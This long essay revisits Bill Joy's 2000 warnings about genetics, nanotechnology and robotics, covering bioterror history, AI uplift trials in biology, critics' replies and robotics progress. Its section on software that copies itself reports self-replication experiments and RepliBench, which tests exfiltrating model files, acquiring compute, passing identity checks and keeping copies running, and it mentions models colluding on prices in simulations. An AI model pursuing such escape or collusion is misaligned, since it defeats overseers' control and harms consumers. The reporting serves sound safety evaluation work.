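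The attacks that succeeded needed little new skill. In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax for the US Army and so had the experience and equipment that an amateur lacks. Neither attack used a disease that spreads easily between people, so self-replication, which Joy thought would multiply the damage, played little part.

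Even so, the barrier can fall. In 2002, a team reported making poliovirus from its genetic sequence after about three years of work. In 2003, a group led by the geneticist Craig Venter assembled the smaller genome of a virus that infects only bacteria in two weeks. By 2018, a Canadian team had reported making horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. All of these researchers were experts, but companies now offer routine services that do much of the work that once required an expert. Lewis and colleagues point out that information is especially dangerous when it can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or practice.

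Their article also warns that writing about dangerous technologies, as Joy did, can give people the idea of using them as weapons. Al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because American officials kept expressing concern about bioterrorism, though the programme produced no usable weapon.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had written about such hazards since 2002. On the website Long Bets, he predicted that a single act of bioterror or bioerror (an accident with the same effect as an attack) would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021. His reasoning resembled Joy's. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he worried about individuals with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker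 bet $400 against him in 2017, with the winnings to go to charity.

The article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) gives both men's views and explains why they differed. Rees thought that rare, extreme events dominate the risk, so years without a disaster prove little. Pinker thought that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a disease, which makes the number who might do it very small. In the earlier invented example, 100 million people with access to a devastating weapon used it ten times a year in total. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the disaster would come about once in a thousand years. Rees could reply that even one disaster would be too many, and that the fraction may grow.

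COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so its outcome depended on whether the virus had jumped from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the deadline passed, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men immediately agreed to wait for clearer evidence.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which closed with the answer No. Pinker won under the agreed rule, but he had already acknowledged in *Betting men* (2024) that winning would not settle the scientific question.

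The test was a poor way to find out whether the virus had leaked. The science writer Ridley, who believes it did, complained in December 2024 that the agencies did not want to take a position. The list included China's agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed. When Ridley asked both men what they believed, Rees said the odds had tilted towards a laboratory. Pinker, who had won the bet, put the probability of a leak at 0.6, which meant he thought he probably should have lost.

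The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In January 2025, after the bet's deadline, the CIA moved towards a laboratory origin, but with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency based this on fresh analysis rather than new evidence and still considered both explanations plausible. Its judgement would not have counted under the bet because it is an intelligence service. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) treats a leak as the true origin. WHO (2025) reported that an expert group advising it concluded that June that the available evidence pointed to animals, but that China had not shared early genetic sequences or information about safety in Wuhan's laboratories. Twenty-three of the group's members repeated in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal source and that nobody could yet be certain. The argument intensified again in July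 2026 when Fauci's pandemic diaries became public, as Carlson reported in *Animal spillover?* (2026).

Even proof of a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology would support only half of Joy's case. It would show that one laboratory mistake could release a replicator that nobody could call back, as Joy feared. But the institute had trained staff, specialised equipment and official funding, so a leak there would not show what a small group could do with knowledge alone.

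### What AI adds to a beginner's skill

Joy did not expect software to teach biology. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might weaken the objection about skill because they do more than repeat published facts. A beginner can describe what went wrong or upload a photograph of it, ask what to try next, and get some of the help an experienced colleague would provide.

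Early trials tested whether language models helped people write plans for biological attacks. In January 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation reported that teams with a language model wrote plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. Later models did better on such exercises. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people using its Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as an internet-only group when they drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The groups were small, and writing a good plan does not show that someone can do the laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive.

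Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore put beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from a known sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. The researchers gave them goals, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no teacher. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies had left the models' safety filters off for the trial.

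Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues did find smaller signs of help. With AI, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, against 55.3% without it, and for 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

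Participants' recorded questions help explain this modest result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for a harder task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they needed to watch someone do the work. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

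The trial is also weak evidence against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge objection, because nine beginners in all, or about one in seventeen, completed the core tasks within eight weeks without a teacher. But the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory stocked with the right materials, which an attacker would have to supply. The beginners also did not have to work in secret, or to obtain or improve a dangerous pathogen.

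AI companies added safeguards without waiting for firmer evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training, and it added filters that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological requests. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Such filters make misuse harder, but they sometimes obstruct legitimate researchers, and they offer little protection once a company releases a model for anyone to download and modify.

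AI can also produce designs that no laboratory has published. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that a model trained on genetic sequences had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Some of the new viruses, used together, overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which could be useful in medicine. The model's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

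These genomes were variations on the one that Venter's group assembled in 2003. They had about 5,400 genetic letters, compared with about 13,500 for influenza and about 186,000 for smallpox. Nearly 95% of the designs failed, and experts had to make and test every one. The result still weakens an assumption shared across the disputes from 2001 to 2012, that dangerous knowledge comes from experiments that researchers can choose not to publish, because withholding a paper has no effect if a model can design a genome without it.

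The barrier has therefore fallen much further for planning and design than for laboratory work. The one large trial of laboratory work found that AI models gave beginners a modest benefit at most, but it tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are considerably stronger. People with laboratory training may gain more than the beginners did, because they can recognise a wrong answer and have the skill to use a right one. Joy expected disturbed individuals to be able to design and make a new disease by 2030, and they are now much closer to designing one than to making it.

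## The reply that robots were far off and society would respond

A published genome does little harm without a laboratory, skilled people and money. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid applied the same kind of reasoning to all three of Joy's technologies within weeks of his essay. They argued that every technology depends on its surroundings, which people can change. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and director of its research centre in Palo Alto, where Drexler and another nanotechnologist, Ralph Merkle, had worked with him. Duguid was a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley. They published a short reply in *The Industry Standard*, a business magazine, on 13 April 2000 and expanded it into a book chapter the following year.

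Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, agreed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics each deserved serious thought. Joy had described these technologies as unstoppable, but Brown and Duguid thought he had missed what could restrain them because he was looking only at the technologies themselves.

### What a forecaster leaves out

They called this mistake tunnel vision, because someone who looks only at a technology leaves out governments, courts, markets, professional bodies, protest movements and customers. They argued that technology and society coevolve, each changing the other, so nobody can predict where a technology will lead without also predicting how people will respond to it.

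They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", or assuming that once somebody has taken the first step, the rest are easy. Their example was Joy's path from a self-copying chain of amino acids to a species of robots. The criticism is weaker when a quantity really does double, because it takes only twenty doublings to get from one to a million. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accepted that digital technologies had grown exponentially in bursts, but replied that people rarely foresee such growth and often predict it where it doesn't happen.

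They used figures to test one prediction by futurists, that the internet would free people from offices to work for themselves. Between 1994 and 1999, as Americans went online in large numbers, the number of self-employed people outside farming fell, for the first time over any five-year period since 1960.

### Household reactors, modified crops and Malthus

In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told readers of a popular magazine that uranium would soon heat and light their homes. A power plant the size of a typewriter would run their cars, and they would make most journeys by family rocket. He admitted that nobody had worked any of this out yet, but called what remained "difficulties of detail".

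In their first version, Brown and Duguid wrote that social forces, including environmentalists, protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties, had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. In the second, they added scientific limits and a shortage of money, which probably explain more of Langer's failure. A reactor small enough for a car would have needed heavy shielding to keep its passengers alive, and this would have prevented its use even without protests.

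Nuclear power is a better example of society slowing a technology. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had around 100 reactors in 2001 and has slightly fewer now. However, much of the public resistance followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and a society can learn this way only from accidents it survives. Nuclear plants are also easy for inspectors to find, whereas Joy warned that the three technologies he feared would not need such large facilities.

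Genetically modified crops were a more recent example. In the late 1990s a few companies seemed certain to transform farming, but then European regulators, Indian protesters and consumers in many countries hindered them. In 2000 StarLink, an American maize that regulators had approved only for animals, turned up in human food. Brown and Duguid reported that the StarLink licence had earned its maker less than $1 million, while dealing with the contamination was costing hundreds of millions. They quoted a disappointed supporter of food biotechnology who had declared the field dead.

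Genetically modified crops continued to spread. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000 and now plant more than 200 million, including over 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton. European farmers grow almost none because of public resistance, but that resistance did not stop planting elsewhere. Resistance in one region would give little protection against a danger that could cross borders by itself.

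The protesters also helped to remove a safeguard against runaway replication. Seed companies had been working on plants with sterile seeds, which would have made modified crops less likely to spread. Monsanto suspended its research after people objected that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. The objection was reasonable but unrelated to the danger of replication, and suspending the research left the crops freer to reproduce.

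The oldest case was the economist Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows only by a fixed amount in that time. After 200 years, or eight doublings, there would be 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. Brown and Duguid pointed out that by 2000 the population had grown only sixfold and the food supply had kept up. Farmers had become much more productive, and people who moved to cities had less need for large families.

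They treated the 256 as a forecast, but Malthus used it to show what could not happen. He thought hunger, disease and late marriage would hold the population down to whatever the food supply allowed. His main point was that anything that reproduces soon meets limits in its surroundings, and Brown and Duguid made a similar point against Joy. Malthus underestimated how far people could raise those limits.

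### Replicators need somewhere to live

A replicator needs raw materials, energy and conditions it can survive in, so people can fight it by changing any of these. Brown and Duguid gave the example of *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was spreading off the coasts of France and California. It flourished where conditions suited it and it had no predators. Unlike native seaweeds, people can organise against a replicator that threatens them. They had already limited bacteria by washing their hands, building sewers and reporting infectious diseases, and computer viruses by sharing fixes and, as a last resort, disconnecting their machines.

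The seaweed's later history supports this argument only where people acted early. In California, divers covered the patches with tarpaulins and poisoned them with chlorine, and officials declared the state free of the weed in 2006. In the Mediterranean, the weed had been growing since the 1980s and had spread too far to remove by the time Brown and Duguid wrote.

They expected artificial replicators to be easier to contain than living ones, because the first ones would be weak and depend on special conditions. They quoted Merkle's observation that such systems work only in carefully controlled artificial environments. The DNA rafts and frog-cell clusters that scientists have made since still work only in such environments.

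Diseases are harder to contain because they live in people. Brown and Duguid wrote that the first lesson for a new virus is "Don't be too efficient", since a virus that kills its hosts too quickly can't spread. In his talk at Stanford in April 2000, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec had already noticed the weakness in this argument. He agreed that diseases tend to become milder in the long run, but said that in the short run a virus can mutate and become incredibly deadly. A disease that dies out for lack of hosts has already killed them, and someone who engineers one to kill people may not care whether it survives.

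Moravec was still optimistic, because he thought a thousand times as many people would work on stopping an engineered disease as had worked on making it. Brown and Duguid placed similar hopes in networks of laboratories, where scientists constantly check one another's work. They thought this would make a leak less likely and easier to trace, and would spread the knowledge needed for a cure. The anthrax letters of 2001 count against their argument, because investigators took years to settle on Bruce Ivins even though he worked among colleagues at his laboratory.

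Unlike some of Joy's critics, Brown and Duguid thought existing institutions would be inadequate. They called for radically new ones, though they did not design any for Joy's technologies. As examples, they pointed to the burst of reforms and new associations in the United States around 1900 and the agencies that governments founded to control atomic energy. They also warned that exaggerating a threat can do harm, as when nineteenth-century politicians used Malthus's argument to justify treating the poor harshly. They feared that panic about replicators might lead to a loss of civil liberties.

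### The Year 2000 fault

A year earlier, Brown and Duguid had been kinder to Malthus, listing him with the novelist H. G. Wells and Joy among those who made "self-unfulfilling prophecies", warnings that prompt people to prevent what they describe. Such warnings do exist, but they are hard to tell from false alarms. If a predicted disaster does not happen, people can disagree about whether society's response prevented it or there was never any danger.

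Their example of foresight that worked has this problem. In both versions they mentioned in passing that society had forestalled "Y2K", the Year 2000 computer fault. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so from 1 January 2000 many programs would read 00 as 1900. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would change the age of someone born in 1940 from 59 to minus 40.

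People feared that banks would lose records, power stations would shut down, and telephones and air traffic control would fail. They also worried about the chips inside factory and hospital equipment, which were hard to inspect. American and Russian officers sat together at an air base in Colorado over the new year so that neither side would mistake a computer failure for a missile attack.

Most estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. Programmers searched old code for dates, rewrote it or replaced whole systems, and tested the results by setting clocks forward.

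Very little went wrong on the night. For a few hours, the US military could not process pictures from some of its spy satellites. Monitoring equipment failed at some Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone. One of the worst known failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The staff did not discover the error until May.

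People soon disagreed about what the quiet night meant. In October 2000, Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* recalled the fault as a failed prediction of the end of the world. Six months earlier, Brown and Duguid had cited it as a success. Both accounts fit what happened. Suppose someone thinks there was a 50% chance that the fault was dangerous, and that if it was, repairs had a 90% chance of preventing serious failures. A quiet new year should lower that 50% only to about 47%.

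A quiet new year in a country that had made few repairs is much better evidence. If a dangerous fault would have left such a country unharmed only one time in five, the same calculation lowers the probability to about 17%. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent relatively little and also had few problems, and the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries relied less on computers and benefited when foreign companies corrected the software they sold worldwide. These countries could also fix small failures as they appeared. Most plausibly, the repairs prevented a great many expensive errors, and civilisation was never likely to collapse.

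Even if the repairs did prevent a disaster, the fault was unusually easy to deal with. Everyone knew the cause and the exact date. The bad code did not copy itself or adapt, and a company that repaired its own computers got most of the benefit. An engineered disease would have none of these features.

### The experts who doubted the robots

Brown and Duguid also thought that intelligent robots were a long way off. They expected software agents to complement people rather than compete with them, because the programs were good at gathering and sorting data but often inept at anything that called for judgment. Robots could not learn in any significant way, they argued, and so would lack simple common sense for a long time. Computer scientists were about as far as ever from building a machine with the language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. Brown and Duguid thought robots'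 greatest handicap was having no social life, and that artificial life would threaten nobody until it could do things like enter a debate, sing in a choir, survive a committee meeting or organise a cartel.

Joy had already debated Moravec before a full lecture hall at Stanford on 1 April 2000, in a public symposium held by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart, 2000) reproduces the announcement, which advertised experts in all the areas concerned. Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection), gave the main talks. The other panellists were Merkle, the programmer John Koza, the astronomer Frank Drake and Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*.

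Hofstadter had not invited anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, so nobody on the panel argued the side Searle had taken in the hotel bar. The panel also had no historian, economist or lawyer, so although it could discuss how fast machines would improve, it was badly equipped to discuss how society might respond.

The panellists disagreed about the machines. Holland thought researchers understood intelligence too poorly to make much progress, and compared the field to fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades without success. Koza had found that evolving a program to do what a brain might do in one second took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on ordinary computers. Kurzweil answered that a program has to learn a skill only once, because people can then copy it. Kelly, who recalls the event in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace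 Humanity by 2100?*, answered that question with a firm no. He expected machines to fill many specialised niches without replacing people altogether.

Kurzweil's reply has held up well. A single AI chip can now do about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Developers use vastly more operations than that to train a model, then run copies for millions of users. Holland was right that researchers lacked a theory of intelligence, but they made rapid progress without one.

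Brown and Duguid also cited a poll in support, from Humanoids 2000, the first international conference on humanoid robots, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September 2000. The organisers asked experts to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings", and the experts' collective answer was zero.

These people knew how limited their machines were. That autumn, MIT News described humanoids that could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board and were less dexterous than a one-year-old. But "eventually" sets no deadline, and the limits of today's robots are a poor basis for certainty about what robots will never do. Rodney Brooks, the director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, was more modest in his opening talk, saying that people were probably completely wrong about how they would use robots in twenty years (MIT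 News, *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future*, 2000).

Brooks (2000), in *People are Morphing into Machines*, wrote that robots would never take over from people because people would by then have merged with their technology, leaving no purely human "us" to replace. Hillis had told Joy much the same over dinner. An expert could also have answered zero for this reason, but it would not have comforted Joy.

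### Reddy, Dertouzos and Lanier

Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, told a conference there on 19 October 2000 that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. According to Scientific American, his reason was that he did not think society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities. This argument was about society rather than hardware, but it was wrong about the money. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and several of the largest openly aim to exceed human abilities.

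Moravec had said at Stanford that a company that makes one process slightly better grows at the expense of its rivals, and he recalled an American industrial slogan of the 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". He concluded that there was essentially no chance of stopping these technologies, and this did not bother him. Kaczynski later gave almost the same reason why nobody could risk holding back.

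Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, disputed the idea that faster computers would become intelligent. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he wrote that moving your arms faster does not make you brighter, and that he could see no technology on the research horizon that would make machines intelligent. He also doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's effects well enough to know whether to give it up. Engineers had built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to save the cost of extra computers, but it succeeded because it let people share information. Joy might have drawn the opposite lesson, since unforeseeable effects can be disastrous.

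In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (Kurzweil, 2001), Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter, and mentioned a conversation in which a computer had translated between his English and another person's German. Dertouzos answered that translation copied one small part of human behaviour, while intelligence meant reasoning with common sense. He then retreated to the more defensible claim that nobody had grounds for saying whether machine intelligence would arrive.

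Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to create virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that poor software would hold the robots back. He accepted that chips would keep improving but saw no sign that programs would. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files, and his much faster new one took all night. He wrote that programs broke before they bent and became harder to repair as they grew. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity just as the robots were about to consume it. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would spend their time maintaining computers.

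Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, called this "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in current difficulties to miss where their field is going. He recalled the biochemists of 1985 who had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. The work would have taken 10,000 years at a constant pace, but only fourteen if the pace doubled every year. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, which was much slower than hardware improved but still exponential.

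Lanier was wrong about what software could become, and Kurzweil was only partly right about how it would improve. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain region by region, and today's language models do not come from brain scans. But he also argued that self-organising systems, such as neural networks, could behave in complex ways without being brittle. Modern AI models are neural networks that learn their abilities from data, so nobody has to program those abilities line by line.

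Another of Lanier's points supports Kaczynski more than the sceptics. He wrote that Americans arranged their finances to get better ratings from the crude programs that calculated their credit, even borrowing money they did not need. He thought people made themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart. If so, people may surrender decisions to machines that are worse at making them, as long as a bank finds the machine cheaper or easier to defend. The argument that people would drift into dependence on machines would then not require the machines to be intelligent or to produce better results for most of the people affected.

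### What robots can do in 2026

The claim that machines could not learn, converse or show common sense has proved wrong. Language models discuss almost any subject in ordinary language, solve unfamiliar problems and argue either side of a debate. In 2024, economists had language models set prices in simulated markets and found that the models kept prices above competitive levels without being told to collude.

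Brown and Duguid may still have been right that people become intelligent by living with other people. Developers got around this by training models on an enormous record of human writing and conversation. Dertouzos also missed the potential of the basic method for training neural networks, which was already well known in 2000. Researchers needed far more data, faster chips and some better designs to get these results from it. Faster chips alone do not make a machine intelligent, but they mattered a great deal.

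The sceptics did better on timing. Twenty-two years passed between their replies and the release of ChatGPT. Moravec told the Stanford audience that by about 2010, household robots with arms would fetch things, put them away and scrub surfaces. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived roughly when he expected, but the more versatile machines did not.

For most of that time, robots' physical skills lagged far behind computers' ability to process language. In 2000 Scientific American joked that a student could still earn a doctorate for building a robot that loaded a dishwasher. The gap has narrowed quickly, in part because robots now learn from recorded demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household challenges explained that a person usually steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers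 then train a model on the recordings. He had thought that spreading peanut butter or inserting a key would require a sense of touch, but robots that relied only on cameras did both, and he said he had wildly underestimated what was possible.

General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that such models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate, pre-trained controller. In September, an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the results after five attempts as astonishingly good.

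More systematic tests followed in November. In one, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The testers added a bonus task with a fragile dishwasher load.

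The robotics company XDOF instead tests models on a physical two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

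Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80% of the time rose from 25% in August to 43% by November. Playground also calculated that robots' relative capability had risen more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. That figure measures the odds that the best system beats an older one, not how useful robots are. Playground, which sells evaluations, added that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

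The experts of 2000 were therefore wrong to treat their robots' clumsiness as a lasting guide to what robots could do. Joy had written that it would be only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, and Brown and Duguid's doubts about that step have held up better. Factory robots can help build other robots, but people still supply the metal, motors, chips and electricity, and no robot can make another from raw materials.

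### Software that copies itself

Software can be copied without mines or smelters. Kurzweil reminded Dertouzos in 2001 that computer viruses already copied themselves, although they were not very intelligent. A language model is also a set of files, which are easy to copy. Running the copy is harder, because the largest models need many expensive chips, and an unauthorised copy would also have to pay for those chips and avoid attention.

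In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available AI models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had given the models suitable tools and told them to copy themselves, and each copy stayed on the same computer system. The experiment showed that a model could carry out the technical steps, but it left out most of the obstacles a model would face outside a laboratory.

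The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, designed RepliBench to measure those obstacles separately. It tests whether models can obtain money and computing power, get their own files out of a protected system, start a copy elsewhere and keep it running. In April 2025 the institute reported that no model it had tested posed a credible threat of copying itself in the real world, but that the best ones could already do many of the steps involved. They struggled most with passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long. By the end of that year, the institute reported that the best models succeeded on about 60% of its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023.

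The institute used simplified settings and asked the models to perform each task, so these scores measure ability, not inclination to escape. They also do not measure how often a model could complete the whole sequence. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four about 13% of the time. At 90% per stage, it would succeed about 66% of the time, so moderate gains on each stage can greatly increase the chance of completing them all.

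Brown and Duguid's argument about surroundings applies better to an escaped AI model than it did to robots. The model would run in data centres that people own, on accounts that somebody pays for, using electricity that an operator can cut off. Computer viruses have long avoided this problem by spreading to millions of ordinary machines, but these can't run the largest models. That limit weakens as smaller models improve and personal computers get faster. People can also share freely downloadable models, which then spread without having to escape. The remaining safeguard is that a company may notice a strange customer and close the account, which depends on whether people still check accounts or have left that to machines too.

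## The dispute over giving up dangerous research

Brown and Duguid expected people to restrain a dangerous technology once they saw what it did. Joy thought that would be too late for anything that copied itself. He proposed relinquishment, which meant deciding beforehand not to develop such technology, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had rejected both shields and escape into space, and saw no other realistic choice.

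### What Joy asked people to give up

Joy never listed the technologies he wanted to give up. Most of his critics took him to mean genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as a whole. But he wrote of giving up "certain GNR technologies", thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and said his main worry about genetic engineering was that somebody could use it to make a plague. He might therefore have wanted to forbid experiments that make diseases deadlier and leave most of biology alone. This vagueness is a serious fault in a proposal to forbid research, because inspectors have to know what to look for.

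Joy wanted everyone to take part in giving up dangerous research. Governments would have to agree among themselves, and companies would have to accept limits on profitable work. He thought the choice would be easier if humanity could first agree on what it wanted and where it was heading, but he did not explain how it might reach that agreement.

Joy considered verification difficult but possible. Inspections would resemble those under a biological weapons treaty, but on an unprecedented scale, and would have to cover computer networks as well as laboratories. He reasoned that checking gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from permitted work. He therefore wanted companies to be far more open about their research, with new kinds of intellectual property protection so that they could show inspectors their work without losing it to competitors. He admitted that people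 would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report forbidden work even if doing so harmed them personally. He was responding to Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop making reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

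The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined Joy's call for a moratorium on nanotechnology, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

### The treaty that Joy took as his model

Joy's "shining example" of giving up dangerous research was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explained that these weapons took enormous effort to create, but other countries and terrorists could then copy them easily, so a country that led their development would help its enemies acquire them.

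The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined. It is a poor model for limiting knowledge, because it forbids weapons rather than research. A government may keep germs or toxins only in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so it may still grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention also provided no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and soon enlarged its weapons programme, using a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had urged the American government to give up biological weapons, and Joy cited his account of that decision. Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation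 plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he was able to investigate in the city and led the team that disproved it.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from insiders, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989. This is good evidence for Joy's proposal to rely on whistleblowers, although Pasechnik came forward seventeen years after the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Without inspections, the Americans also could not prove that they were keeping their promise. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in a hidden American programme until he toured the old American sites in December 1991.

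The American decision still made sense, because it did not depend on Soviet honesty. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological weapons of doubtful military use. It also stopped producing discoveries that others could steal. But Joy needed a ban that stopped everyone, since a single laboratory could release a replicator. Even the huge Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for almost twenty years, and a small group would be much harder to find.

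Negotiators later spent more than six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001, the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk. Joy had predicted this conflict between inspections and commercial secrecy a year earlier.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which Joy also cited, has worked better. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member governments had declared. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so declarations are not always complete. But a chemical arsenal is harder to hide than a biological one, because it requires tonnes of material, while a few bacteria are enough to start a culture.

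### Kurzweil's narrower remedy

Kurzweil took the dangers as seriously as Joy did but disagreed about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that Kaczynski would give up all technology and that Joy would give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil himself favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up only particular dangerous designs.

He thought nobody could stop a whole field. Engineers in every industry were making things smaller for their own reasons, so there was no single nanotechnology programme that a government could cancel. He thought any company or country that held back would ruin itself economically. Even if a ban were possible, he asked, who would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their treatments because a terrorist might misuse the same methods?

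Kurzweil supported this by quoting an unnamed "observer", who wrote that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. He then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski, much as he had in his book. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers could not be separated but thought the benefits were greater.

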